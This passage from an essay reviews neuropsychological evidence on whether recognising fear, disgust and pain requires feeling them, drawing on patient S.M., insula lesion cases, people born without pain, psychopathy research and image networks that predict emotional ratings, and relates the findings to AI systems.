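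Her lack of fear is hard to notice in conversation. In *Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage* (2007), two experienced clinical psychologists interviewed her without knowing her history. Both concluded that she expressed a normal range of emotion, and neither thought she needed a psychiatric diagnosis. They noticed that she described terrible events dispassionately and seemed to have little sense of danger, and they thought her resilient, even "heroic".

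### What S.M. knows about fear

S.M. correctly remarked that most people would probably find the films scary, though she had no fear of her own to go on. *Fear and the Human Amygdala* (Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues, 1995) describes earlier interviews in which she showed that she knows what frightens people, such as a threat or being alone in a dark alley at night. She also knows that a frightened person's heart pounds and that he may scream or try to run away. When the researchers gave her 28 emotion words to sort by similarity, she grouped "afraid", "scared", "worried", "terrified" and "alarmed" together, and her sorting as a whole was normal.

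This knowledge does little to protect her. The pet shop employee told her repeatedly that the larger snakes were not safe, and she still wanted to touch one. Feinstein and colleagues think her difficulty in noticing threats and learning to avoid them has probably contributed to how often her life has been in danger. Most people who think a snake might bite are reluctant to reach for it, but S.M. can have the thought without the reluctance. So an agent may be able to say accurately what frightens people and still fail to protect itself, and that failure does not mean it misunderstands other people.

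S.M. may have felt fear as a child, which limits the comparison between her and a machine. Adolphs and colleagues could not date her brain damage exactly, but Urbach-Wiethe disease usually causes such damage gradually through late childhood and adolescence, and they thought she had probably developed an ordinary concept of fear before then. If so, her knowledge of fear may come partly from memory.

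### Why she misreads frightened faces

S.M. is much worse at recognising fear in a face than at talking about it. In the 1995 study, she looked at 39 photographs of faces, most of them posed to express one of six emotions, and rated from 0 to 5 how happy, sad, disgusted, angry, afraid and surprised each person looked. So did 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain, six with damage to only one amygdala and seven healthy people. S.M. rated the fear in frightened faces and the surprise in surprised ones five standard deviations below the average of the 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and the anger in angry faces three below. Her ratings of the other emotions were normal, and so were the ratings of the people who had one intact amygdala.

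She repeated the test six months later and did no better. In one session she often took the frightened faces for surprised or angry ones, and in the other she gave them low scores on every emotion. She could tell that the people in the photographs felt something, and she never mistook their fear for happiness. She mainly missed how afraid they were. She still gave the frightened faces her highest ratings for fear, though these were low. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that she worked out her answers from features such as wide eyes, or by ruling out the emotions she could recognise.

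S.M. likes to draw and had taken a correspondence course in it, so the researchers asked her to draw each of the six expressions from memory. She drew five of them skilfully, but said she did not know what a fearful face would look like. After much prompting and several failed attempts, she drew a cowering figure in profile with its hair on end. She had evidently learned to represent fear through posture and hair, but no facial expression came to mind.

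These findings looked like the paired deficit that simple simulation theory predicts. Adolphs and colleagues instead proposed that the amygdala links the sight of a frightened face to everything a person knows about fear. On their account, S.M. sees the face normally and knows about fear, but seeing the face does not bring that knowledge to mind.

Ten years later, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found a simpler explanation. In *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005), they showed S.M. and healthy volunteers a frightened or a happy face about 3,000 times, with only small patches of it visible each time. From the patches that led to correct answers, they calculated which parts of the face each person relied on. The healthy volunteers relied on the eyes to identify fear, but S.M. did not. When she looked at whole faces, she did not spontaneously look at the eyes.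 This was true for every expression, but it mattered most for fear because the eyes are the best clue to it.

The researchers then told her to look at the eyes, and her recognition of fear became normal. The improvement was temporary because it depended on the instruction.

The instruction changed where S.M. looked, and nothing suggests that it also made her afraid. This is a serious difficulty for the view that people must re-create fear to recognise it. A simulation theorist could answer that she was now inferring fear from wide eyes, while other people still recognise it by mirroring. That may be true, but a theorist who says so concedes that inference is enough to recognise fear. The amygdala seems to contribute a habit of looking in the right place. People may need something like fear to acquire that habit, but an agent that examines every part of a picture anyway would not.

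Eyes do not explain everything, though. S.M. has also had trouble hearing fear in music.

### Other patients, and Barrett's objection

Bastiaansen and colleagues report that about half of the amygdala patients in the literature recognise fear normally, unlike S.M., which suggests that a working amygdala is not necessary for recognising fear. Calder (2001) discusses a study of nine such patients. As a group they did worst on fear, but some had no obvious difficulty with it. Two whose amygdalae were completely destroyed had earlier performed normally for every emotion on the same test that S.M. failed.

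The age at which the damage occurs may explain some of the variation. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* says that people who lose the amygdala later in life recognise frightened faces normally, whereas S.M. lost hers very early. Perhaps people need the amygdala to learn what fear looks like, but not to use that knowledge afterwards. Theory-theorists could accept this explanation, but it does not fit easily with the 1995 estimate that S.M.'s damage developed over late childhood and adolescence, by which time a child has seen many frightened faces.

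These patients count against simulation theory only if they also feel no fear. A patient who both recognises and feels fear fits the theory, even if her amygdala is damaged. A normal score on a face test therefore needs to be paired with evidence that the patient does not feel fear.

Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks researchers have misread S.M. from the start. In 2018 she pointed out that the test faces are posed, that frightened people often do not widen their eyes, and that wide eyes can mean other things. A person who has trouble with such photographs may have trouble with wide eyes rather than with fear. This would explain why S.M. also underrated surprise and anger, which widen the eyes too, and why she could draw the cowering body and the hair but not the face. Outside the face tests, S.M. has recognised fear in photographs of body postures and in a neighbour during a thunderstorm. She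 also did use the eyes when asked whether a face was a man's or a woman's.

Barrett also doubts that S.M. is fearless. S.M. has spontaneously reported dread and worry, and she has put off medical treatment because she remembered how much it had hurt before. Barrett thinks the amygdala helps the rest of the brain notice what is uncertain and worth learning about, including where other people are looking, and is not the centre of a fear system. On this view, S.M. would anticipate only the most intense threats without it.

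Barrett's point about the photographs is strong, and the eye-gaze experiment supports it. Her point about S.M.'s feelings fits less well with the diary, where "nervous" scored as low as "afraid" for three months. Still, it is safer to say that S.M. feels very little fear of things she sees and hears than to say that she cannot feel fear at all.

### Panic without an amygdala

An experiment in 2013 confirmed that S.M. can feel fear. The 2011 paper had predicted that a threat from inside the body, such as the pain of a heart attack, might cause fear through the brainstem, without the amygdala. In Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013), *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, S.M. and two other patients, who are identical twins, inhaled air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation.

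All three patients had panic attacks. The British Psychological Society's *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala* (2013) describes how S.M. clutched at the mask within seconds and cried for help. Her body went rigid after the researchers took the mask off, and it was half a minute before she began to calm down and let go of the experimenter's hand. She called it the worst feeling she had ever had. The patients panicked again when the researchers repeated the procedure, but ordinary air did not trouble them. Of 12 people with intact amygdalae, only three panicked. Those three felt about as much fear as the patients did, with similar changes in heart rate, but unlike the patients, they became anxious when they saw the researchers getting the apparatus ready.

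That difference supports the idea that the amygdala connects fear to things in the outside world. Suffocation could terrify the patients, but the sight of a mask that was about to suffocate them could not. The experimenters also suggested that a healthy amygdala restrains panic, since the patients panicked more often than the controls. This suggestion is more of a guess, because there were only three patients and 12 controls.

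The result is consistent with both sides of the dispute between Jaak Panksepp and Joseph LeDoux. A panic that bypasses the amygdala and starts in the brainstem fits Panksepp's view that old circuits generate raw fear by themselves. It also fits LeDoux's view that fear depends on the cortex interpreting a situation as dangerous, because the patients' cortex could still interpret the suffocation that way.

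All three patients said the feeling was new to them, but they called it fear or panic. They resemble Jackson's Mary, if on her first day outside the black-and-white room she could look at a tomato and say that this must be red. What they had learned from other people was evidently enough for them to identify the feeling, though they may instead have half remembered it from childhood. The experiment makes S.M. a less perfect test case for how people understand other minds. She has most of the machinery for fear but lacks the connection that lets a snake set it off. If a theorist claims that she understands fear through some remnant of the feeling, critics can no longer reply that she has none.

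### Patients who lost their disgust

The evidence from disgust is more favourable to simulation theory. In autumn 2000, Andrew Calder and colleagues in Cambridge described a 25-year-old man, N.K., whose stroke had damaged his insula, the region active in the scanning studies of disgust, and his putamen, a structure deeper in the brain. According to Bower's *Man's brain incurs disgusting loss*, N.K. had average intelligence and good sight and hearing, and the researchers compared him with 20 healthy adults.

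N.K. was poor at recognising disgust in other people but had no such difficulty with other emotions. HUM-MOLGEN's *Specialized Brain System Involved In Both Recognition And Experience Of Disgust* (2000) reports that this was true of voices as well as faces. A failure to look at the right part of the face therefore cannot fully explain this. On questionnaires about how he would react to various situations, his scores for anger and fear were ordinary, but he scored significantly lower than other people for disgust.

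As simple simulation theory predicts, one emotion has faded along with the ability to recognise it through two senses. A second patient, B., had lesions that, like N.K.'s, included the front of the insula. From the two cases, Bastiaansen and colleagues conclude that this region is essential both for feeling disgust and for seeing it in others. They add that electrically stimulating the region makes people nauseous, which suggests that the region helps produce the feeling rather than merely responding to it. Together with the scanning experiments in healthy volunteers, this is the strongest evidence for simulation from patients.

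The evidence still comes from only two people, and B.'s case is complicated because an infection had destroyed large parts of his brain, including both amygdalae, and left him with severe memory loss. In *Dissociable neural systems for recognizing emotions*, Adolphs, Tranel and Damasio (2003) cautiously conclude from his case that retrieving knowledge about emotions depends on widely distributed brain structures, and that which ones matter depends partly on what the person is looking at or listening to.

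Researchers are also more likely to write up a patient with a rare and selective loss than one whose results are normal. When they have looked for other patients like N.K., they have often found none. *Dynamical predictions of insular hubs for social cognition* mentions a patient with a stroke in the right insula who felt disgust and recognised it. A 2023 study of stroke patients, *Structural integrity of the insula and emotional facial recognition performance following stroke*, finds no special role for the insula in disgust, though it does link damage on the left to trouble with facial expressions more generally. The disgust result agrees with earlier work on people who had had surgery on one insula and could still recognise disgust normally.

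Holtmann, Bruchmann and colleagues (2020), in *Lateralized Deficits of Disgust Processing After Insula-Basal Ganglia Damage*, called the single-case findings "rather disparate" and compared groups of patients instead. They concluded that the effect on disgust depends on which side of the brain is damaged. This might explain why disgust was impaired in N.K., whose stroke was on the left, but spared in the patient whose stroke was on the right. It would not explain why N.K.'s results differ from those of the 2023 study, which contradicts earlier reports of impaired disgust recognition after damage to the left insula.

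These negative results undermine the claim that the insula is where simulation of disgust takes place. They weaken simulation theory itself less than they seem to, because the man with the right-sided stroke could still both feel and recognize disgust. His case fits the theory as well as that of N.K., who lost much of both abilities.

N.K.'s two losses might also have separate causes, since a single stroke can destroy two neighbouring but unrelated mechanisms. Or the stroke might have damaged his knowledge of disgust, as a theory-theorist would argue.

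Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that damages the putamen and nearby structures, makes the last possibility more plausible. *Disgust and Huntington's disease* compared 14 patients with 14 healthy people of similar age and education on seven tests. The patients reacted abnormally to unpleasant smells and had trouble recognising disgust in wordless sounds, as simulation theory predicts. They were also worse at classifying disgusting pictures and saying what causes disgust, although their understanding of words about disgust was normal. People who lose some of their disgust may also lose some of their knowledge of what disgusts people, and either loss could explain their poor recognition. Because the disease damages much more than the putamen, we can't tell from these patients which loss came first.

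The disgust cases suggest that feeling disgust and recognising it often go together in people, and a shared mechanism is one good explanation. They do not show that nobody could recognise disgust without feeling it. N.K. had felt disgust normally until his stroke. If he had always relied on his own reactions to recognise disgust in others, he might have had little reason to learn another way, and he would have struggled once those reactions failed. Someone who had never felt disgust would have had to learn another way from the beginning.

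### People born unable to feel pain

Nobody has described a group of people born without disgust, but some people are born unable to feel pain. Pain is not usually counted as an emotion, though it is unpleasant in much the same way and other people respond to it with sympathy. In congenital insensitivity to pain, a genetic defect affects the thin nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals from the body. These people's brains are intact, unlike those of S.M. and N.K.

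Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, asked whether people who had felt almost no pain since birth could judge the pain of others. They recruited 12 such patients and a larger group of people who feel pain normally. The patients showed no discomfort at prolonged pinpricks, hard pinching, or contact with things at 0 or 50 degrees Celsius, according to *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), a blog post that describes the methods.

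In the first test, a questionnaire, participants read short descriptions of events, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated how painful each would be from 1 to 10. The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the controls'. In the second test, participants looked at faces and judged whether each person was in pain, and the patients' judgments were very similar to the controls'.

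For the third test, the researchers used clips of accidents from a website of funny videos, such as a boxer badly twisting his ankle and a gymnast falling from the horizontal bar. The clips contained no visible or audible reaction from the injured person, so participants had to judge the pain from the accident alone. The patients rated the pain significantly lower than the controls did, their ratings varied more, and they felt less distress as they watched.

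In both the questionnaire and the videos, participants had to work out the pain from its cause, but the questionnaire gave them more help. A description such as "a tooth drilled without a painkiller" already contains most of the answer, because the words were chosen to describe something that hurts and everybody has heard people talk about dentists. A video of a man landing on his back beside a skateboard has no description, so the viewer has to notice how hard he fell and what he landed on, and know what that does to a back. People who have felt the pain of a fall can draw on their own experience. The patients would have had to learn from watching others, and they could have learned least from accidents in which nobody cried out or grimaced.

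Some patients did much better than others. Patients and controls also completed a questionnaire on emotional, or affective, empathy. The patients' scores were normal as a group, but those with higher scores gave higher pain ratings for both the faces and the accidents. Among the controls, empathy and pain ratings were unrelated. It seems that people who know pain from experience can judge an injury without caring much about the victim, while people who don't have to make an effort to sympathize. With only 12 patients, the correlation could easily be a fluke or depend heavily on one or two people, so the finding needed support from other evidence.

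In 2009, Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues scanned the brains of 13 patients who could not feel pain and 13 controls while showing them images of injuries and pained faces. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that two regions, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, responded in both groups. Many researchers had thought these regions were a mirror system for pain, but the patients had no pain of their own to mirror. Danziger told Science News (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*) that his team had expected a huge difference between the groups and "saw the contrary."

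In the patients but not the controls, higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions along the midline of the brain that help people take another's perspective. This matches the pattern of the 2006 ratings. Stronger activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex went with stronger bodily arousal only in the controls. Danziger's team concluded that the patients make up for the missing sensation by deliberately imagining the other person's emotional state. They may draw on their own experience of grief or rejection, which involve some of the same regions.

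There are other ways to read the patients' scans. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* suggests that the two shared regions may respond to anything important and not to pain in particular, or that the patients' brains developed differently. That study also used hypnosis to reduce pain in people who normally feel it, and their brains then responded less to the pain of others. So in people who have always felt pain, their own pain and their response to other people's pain do seem to be connected, even if people who never felt pain can manage without the connection. The patients' scans also could not measure the amygdala, because nearby bone interferes with the signal, and Danziger thinks that a mirror system for pain might exist there or somewhere else.

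Other researchers emphasise what the patients lack. *The Anatomy of Suffering* cites them as people with blunted responses to others' pain. This fairly describes their reactions to the accident videos, but leaves out their responses to the questionnaire and the faces.

These patients are mixed evidence for simulation theory. They recognise pain in faces without ever having felt it, which should be impossible under the simple version of the theory. A defender can reply that they simulate pain with a related feeling, such as grief, and the link with emotional empathy gives this some support. If so, the patients are a less reliable guide to machines, because they lack only one feeling and still know what it is for something to be unbearable. An agent that had never felt anything would have no related feeling to use. It would have to recognise pain from knowledge alone, and even the less empathic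 patients, who had other feelings, recognised it rather badly.

### How the patients answer the first three questions

The disgust row combines N.K. and B. with the Huntington's patients, who took more of the relevant tests but have a more widespread illness.

| What is missing | Does the patient know what the feeling is and what causes it? | Does the patient recognise it when someone expresses it? | Does the patient predict it from an event alone? |
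|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of outside threats (S.M.) | Yes, though perhaps partly from childhood | Poorly in faces, but normally when told to look at the eyes; about half of other amygdala patients do so normally | Yes in the few instances on record, such as the frightening films |
| Disgust (N.K. and B.; 14 Huntington's patients) | The Huntington's patients understand the words but know less about the causes | Poorly, in N.K.'s case in both faces and voices | The Huntington's patients do worse than controls with disgusting pictures |
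| Pain (12 people insensitive from birth) | Yes | Yes, in faces | Yes from a written description; they underestimate it in filmed accidents, especially if they score low on empathy |

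## People with psychopathic traits

Psychopathy also weakens fear. Unlike S.M.'s brain damage, it is common enough in prisons for researchers to test dozens of people at once. It is a personality disorder that combines a lack of empathy and remorse, shallow emotions and weak attachments with impulsive and often criminal behaviour. People with psychopathy often frighten others, and they may not notice the fear they cause or may notice it and carry on.

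Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An interviewer questions a prisoner about his life, reads his file and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, such as lack of remorse and poor self-control. According to *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025), people in the general population typically score 4 or 5 out of 40, and the usual threshold for a diagnosis is 30. The threshold is a convention, because psychopathic traits vary continuously across the population. Researchers can therefore also study them in students, using questionnaires. Even in prison studies, the "high psychopathy" group often has an average score below 30. So most of the people described here have muted fear, and very few have no fear at all.

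### Weakened fear

People normally jump harder at a sudden noise when they are under threat. Abigail Marsh's review, *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, describes several experiments in which threat had less of this effect on psychopathic offenders. They also sweat and frown less while waiting for something unpleasant, and the prospect of an electric shock or of losing points in a computer game changes their behaviour less.

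Their own reports of their feelings agree with these measurements. When Marsh and her colleagues asked adolescents to recall frightening events, those with psychopathic traits remembered fewer changes in their breathing and muscle tension than the others did, and two of them said they had never felt fear. Judges found their events just as frightening as the other adolescents' events. The psychologist Robert Hare interviewed a bank robber who had noticed that tellers shook, and that one had vomited over the banknotes. He supposed that she was "pretty messed up inside, but I don't know why". When Hare asked how he would feel if someone pointed a gun at him, he described what he would do instead. But when Hare asked whether his heart ever pounded, he said, "Of course! I'm not a robot", and explained that it happened during sex and fights.

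The robber's answer fits a wider pattern. Excitement about rewards and anger seem to be normal or even heightened in psychopathy, and the little evidence available suggests that disgust is intact.

Researchers disagree about why fear is weaker in people with psychopathic traits. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal of fear-evoking stimuli* recounts an early experiment in which David Lykken sounded a buzzer before giving people electric shocks. Psychopathic participants sweated less in anticipation, which Lykken took as a sign that they had little fear. Some later theorists think that such people process the warning less thoroughly, so it doesn't frighten them. The paper's own results suggest another possibility, since people with more psychopathic traits tended to approach frightening things and enjoy them.

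If some people find fear mild or even pleasant, they may badly misjudge what it is like for others. One sex offender admitted that his victims were frightened but said he did not really understand it: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." He attributed the right emotion to his victims but used his own experience to judge how bad it was, an egocentric error that simulation theory predicts.

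### Faces and voices

Several meta-analyses have combined the many small studies of emotion recognition, with somewhat different results. Künecke, Mokros and colleagues (2018) compare three of them in *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*. In 2008, Marsh and James Blair found that antisocial people were worse than others at recognising fear and sadness, especially fear. They found no difference between psychopathic and other antisocial people, so their result is weak evidence about psychopathy in particular. In *Not just fear and sadness*, Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues (2012) analysed 26 studies of psychopathy with 1,376 participants. They found deficits in recognising several emotions in both faces and voices, including happiness and surprise in faces.

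In the 2025 meta-analysis of 13 studies of adults, the high-psychopathy groups were worse at reading faces overall by 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.41). The average person in these groups did better than roughly 40% of people in the comparison groups. S.M.'s difficulty with frightened faces was far greater, though it was measured on a different test. The analysis does not give separate figures for each emotion, so it cannot show whether fear is the hardest to recognise.

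Many studies find no deficit in recognizing emotions from faces. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* counts 33 studies that measured accuracy, only 13 of which linked psychopathy to worse performance. In one of the others, *An examination of autonomic and facial responses to prototypical facial emotion expressions*, psychopathy made no difference to how accurately imprisoned men identified emotions or how intense they rated them. Studies with small samples can easily miss a small effect, as happened in the experiments on snakes and spiders, so these results are compatible with a slight deficit but hard to reconcile with a large one.

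Marsh thinks the evidence supports simulation theory, because the emotion that psychopathic people feel least is also the one they recognise worst. *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear* supports her with its finding that, among offenders, callous traits went with poorer recognition of frightened faces but not of any other expression. Dawel and colleagues' results fit the theory less neatly, because they also show trouble recognising happiness and surprise. If people recognise an emotion by re-creating it, those who feel happiness and surprise normally should have no trouble recognising them in others.

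Another possible explanation is that people with psychopathic traits miss fear in faces because they don't look at the eyes. Children with these traits recognise fear better when told to look there, as S.M. did. But Marsh argues that looking in the wrong place cannot explain why psychopathic people also have trouble recognising frightened voices and written sentences that would frighten someone.

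Künecke and colleagues tested one form of mirroring directly. They showed 261 men, including offenders with high and low psychopathy scores, films of faces turning angry, happy or sad, and recorded activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together. This muscle usually tenses when people see an angry or sad face and relaxes when they see a happy one. It responded similarly in all three groups, which counts against the idea that psychopathic people lack mirroring in general. The researchers did not test fear, because no facial muscle responds to it reliably enough.

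### Judging what will frighten someone

An agent that cannot recognize fear in a face might still be able to predict what will frighten people. Marsh and Elise Cardinale tested this with 100 short statements, each written to evoke anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness. "You better watch your back" was one of the statements meant to evoke fear. In the version reported in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015), 40 people from Georgetown University and the surrounding area judged how acceptable it would be to say each statement to someone. They then chose the emotion the listener would feel and the one they would feel themselves.

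People with more psychopathic traits found it more acceptable to make the threats (a correlation of 0.35). They were also somewhat less likely to predict that the listener would be afraid, but this correlation was weaker (−0.29) and just short of statistical significance. An earlier experiment with the same statements had found both effects. Psychopathic traits correlated more strongly (−0.38) with how much fear people expected to feel themselves, and this expected fear statistically accounted for part of the link between psychopathy and finding the threats acceptable. This fits the idea that people consider how they would react themselves before deciding whether a threat matters, but 40 people are too few to establish it.

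Cardinale and Marsh then wrote stories that separate fear from injury. In one, a stranger in a park laughs at you and you throw a rock at him as hard as you can. In different versions, the rock knocks him unconscious or you deliberately miss, and he either sees it coming or doesn't. When you miss, he flinches, cries out and runs away if he saw the rock, and otherwise walks on unaware.

In two experiments, with 39 and 51 participants, people with above-average psychopathy scores agreed with the other participants about how frightened the victims were. They also agreed that injuring someone was worse than not injuring him. But they thought that terrifying a man with a near miss was no worse than throwing a rock he never noticed, while people with lower scores thought it was clearly worse.

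This is the best evidence that people can recognise fear and still give it little weight, but it has limits. The stories describe the victim flinching and crying out, so readers hardly had to foresee anything. The effect appeared only when the researchers split the participants into a high and a low half, and in the second experiment the two halves' judgments about frightening someone narrowly missed differing significantly. None of the participants were prisoners, and few would have come near a diagnosis. Still, those who thought it more acceptable to frighten people also reported more bullying and other aggression for gain, though not significantly more aggression in response to provocation.

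People with psychopathic traits therefore seem to have both problems. They sometimes fail to foresee that others will be afraid, and they more consistently judge that causing fear is acceptable.

### What changes when someone asks them to empathise

In most brain studies of psychopathy, participants only watch what they are shown. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that such studies can show that psychopathic people do not respond normally to emotion, but cannot show that they are unable to. They may be able to respond normally when asked to pay attention to the emotion.

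In 2013, Harma Meffert and her colleagues compared how psychopathic offenders respond to another person's pain spontaneously with how they can respond on request. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes how they scanned the brains of the offenders and a control group while the participants watched films of a hand being hurt, and again while the same things were done to their own hands. When the participants simply watched, the offenders' brain activity overlapped less with their response to their own pain than the controls' did. The difference was much smaller when the researchers asked the participants to imagine what the person in the film was feeling.

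Meffert's results suggest that psychopathic people can share another person's pain but seldom do so unless asked. *Rational, emotional, or both?* mentions a similar finding by Drayton and colleagues, whose psychopathic participants did not automatically take another person's perspective but could do so deliberately. However, Meffert measured only brain activity, and a normal-looking scan does not prove that an offender understood what the victim felt, or that he cared.

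Telling people with psychopathic traits to imagine another person's pain does not always help them respond to it. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) asked 121 male prisoners to imagine other people in pain. The higher a man scored on the callous and manipulative side of the psychopathy checklist, the less his amygdala and insula responded. Among the most psychopathic prisoners, these scores also predicted the response of the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. These men may have enjoyed imagining the pain, but the scans cannot show this because the region has many other functions.

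Prisoners with psychopathic traits also make more mistakes when asked directly what another person feels. In *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions in neural activity during affective perspective-taking* (2020), Deming, Dargis and colleagues showed 94 male prisoners pictures of two people interacting, with a shape covering one of the faces. The prisoners had to choose which of two expressions belonged behind the shape. Those with higher psychopathy scores were less accurate for fear, happiness and sadness, but not for anger. They had weaker brain responses than other prisoners only when the hidden emotion was fear.

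This result may not contradict Meffert's. The prisoners saw each picture for less than two seconds on average, so they had little time for deliberate imagination and may have relied on quicker reactions. They were also looking for the right answer, whereas Meffert's offenders were trying to imagine a feeling.

Some psychopathic people may judge other people's feelings correctly by a different process from the one most people use. In *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy*, 11 imprisoned psychopaths judged other people's feelings about as well as healthy volunteers did, but with less activity in the amygdala and other brain regions. Cardinale and Marsh cite similar findings from moral judgements, in which people with many psychopathic traits seem to rely more on abstract reasoning and general knowledge. If so, they resemble an agent that applies a theory of other people's feelings where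 most people would simulate those feelings.

### Do they understand perfectly and not care?

Psychopathic people seem to be normal at working out what others know or believe, but worse at working out how others feel. A confidence trickster with psychopathy may know exactly what his victim believes about an investment but underestimate how frightened she will be when she learns that her savings have gone. Deming and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile the mistakes their prisoners made with the common claim that psychopaths understand emotions perfectly and merely do not care. Marsh's review comes close to that claim when it describes their cognitive empathy as unimpaired.

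People with psychopathic traits do not understand others' emotions perfectly, but their deficits are too small to explain much cruelty. The bank robber could see that the teller was terrified, and he could tell that he had made her vomit even without understanding why. Indifference probably accounts for more of the harm. It may also account for some of the mistakes, since a person who does not care how others feel has little reason to look closely at their faces or imagine being in their place. Studies so far cannot distinguish this lack of interest from a real inability, and *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* suggests that the emotional problems in psychopathy may arise through several processes.

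### How far a machine resembles them

The difference between ability and spontaneous use applies to AI systems too. An AI system might correctly answer that a blunt medical letter will frighten the patient, yet write such a letter when a doctor asks it to summarise the test results, because the request doesn't mention fear. Tests that ask directly about feelings would miss this failure. The rock-throwing stories also show that correctly estimating someone's fear does not by itself give a reason to avoid causing it. An AI system would need to get such a reason from its training or instructions.

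The comparison fails because of what psychopathic people want. One questionnaire measures psychopathy partly by whether people agree that "My main purpose in life is getting as many goodies as I can." Many are also grandiose, manipulative and quick to anger when frustrated. These motives help explain why they use other people's fear to get money, sex or power. S.M. has less fear than most of them but does not behave this way. Her case gives us reason to doubt that lacking affective empathy would by itself make a machine antisocial, though the machine could still do harm while pursuing some other goal.

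The way researchers select participants also exaggerates the link between lacking empathy and hurting people. Both callousness and antisocial behaviour add to a person's checklist score, and most studies recruit prisoners, so they are less likely to include callous people who have never broken the law.

Psychopathic people also feel some fear themselves, which can mislead them about other people's fear. The sex offender had not minded being afraid, and he thought his victims' terror was something like that. An AI system that has never been afraid has no such experience to generalise from, and most of what it has read about fear comes from people who found it dreadful.

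## Machines that predict how pictures make people feel

Some AI systems have never felt fear or been trained on descriptions of it. An object-recognition network learns from a million or more examples to identify what a photograph shows from its pixels. It has no body, and nobody teaches it about emotion. If researchers can still use such a network to predict how people feel about a picture, much of the information an outsider needs for that prediction must be available from images alone.

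Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tried this with 180 networks, 160 of which had learned from images without any text. Most of their analysis uses OASIS, a public set of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. In earlier research, 822 people each looked at about 225 of these photographs and rated either the valence or the arousal of their own reactions on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared the networks' predictions with these ratings.

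### From pixels to a predicted rating

A network processes a photograph in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. Early layers respond to simple things such as edges, and later ones to more complex patterns, such as those distinguishing a snake from a garden hose. Conwell and colleagues ran all 900 photographs through each network and recorded these numbers, called features, at every layer. Some layers produce an enormous number of features, which the researchers compressed to 5,830 in a way that roughly preserved how similar any two photographs were.

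They then left the network unchanged and fitted a linear readout, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to predict the average human rating. They set one photograph aside and found the weights that best reproduced people's ratings of the other 899. Because there could be more features than photographs, they used a method that penalises large weights. Without the penalty, the readout could have matched all 899 ratings perfectly and still been useless for a new picture. They used the weights to predict the rating of the photograph they had set aside, then repeated the procedure for each of the other photographs and correlated the 900 predictions with the 900 real averages.

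Across 72 object-recognition networks, the mean correlation was 0.688 for arousal and 0.663 for valence. (These figures are slightly flattering, because the researchers used the best layer of each network and picked it using the same photographs.)

Although the two correlations are similar, the predictions were closer to the group average than 78% of individual raters were for arousal, but only 17% for valence. People disagree a great deal about how activating a picture is, and one person's arousal ratings correlated on average at only 0.481 with the average of everyone else's. They agree much more about how pleasant a picture is, so most raters exceeded the networks' valence correlation of 0.663. The arousal result does not mean that the networks are better than most people at judging what others feel, because the raters were reporting their own feelings, not trying to guess the average,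 whereas the researchers had fitted the readout to predict it.

No prediction could correlate perfectly with the average ratings, because they depend partly on who happened to take part. To estimate this noise ceiling, Conwell and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into two random halves and checked how well the halves agreed. After a correction for the smaller size of each half, the agreement was 0.963 for arousal. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the ratings that a prediction accounts for, so they divided the square of the networks' correlation by the square of the ceiling:

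0.688² ÷ 0.963² ≈ 0.473 ÷ 0.927 ≈ 0.51

The average network explains about half of the variation in arousal ratings that any prediction could explain, and 45% for valence. The best purely visual network, which had learned from 14 million images, reached 72.9%, but that figure is an average over arousal, valence and two sets of beauty ratings.

### Who supplies the meaning

The main objection to calling this a prediction by an "affectless" machine is that the readout learns from human ratings. The network distinguishes a spider from a kitten, but nothing in it marks the spider as unpleasant. The readout learns that from people's ratings of other photographs. If the raters had loved spiders and found kittens repulsive, the same network with different readout weights might have predicted their feelings just as well.

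The networks still contribute substantially to the predictions. Conwell and colleagues fitted the same kind of readout to untrained copies of the networks, with random internal connections. Although these readouts learned from the same human ratings, every trained network beat its untrained copy on every scale. The features that predicted feelings best came from the last layers, and the correlation rose by about 0.42 on average from the first layer to the last. Among 24 networks with the same design but trained on different visual tasks, the two trained to recognise objects and scenes did best. Networks that learned from the same images without labels did as well as those that learned with them. The distinctions a system needs to tell things apart seem to be largely the ones that predict people's feelings.

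A readout fitted to people's ratings of one set of pictures has limited use on others, though. One fitted to beauty ratings of landscapes in one set predicted those in another with a correlation of about 0.46. One fitted to beauty ratings of faces was almost useless for the OASIS pictures, with a correlation of 0.055.

Conwell and colleagues take their results as evidence that perception contributes more to feelings than many psychological theories allow. They may be right, but good prediction isn't enough to show it. Suppose a man looks at a photograph of a snake, judges that the snake could kill him and feels uneasy as a result. His judgment caused the unease, but the network's snake features would predict it just as well as if the sight alone had caused it.

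OASIS also has no separate ratings for fear and disgust. People would probably rate pictures of a spider about to strike and a festering wound as unpleasant and arousing, so a readout could predict those ratings correctly without distinguishing frightening pictures from disgusting ones.

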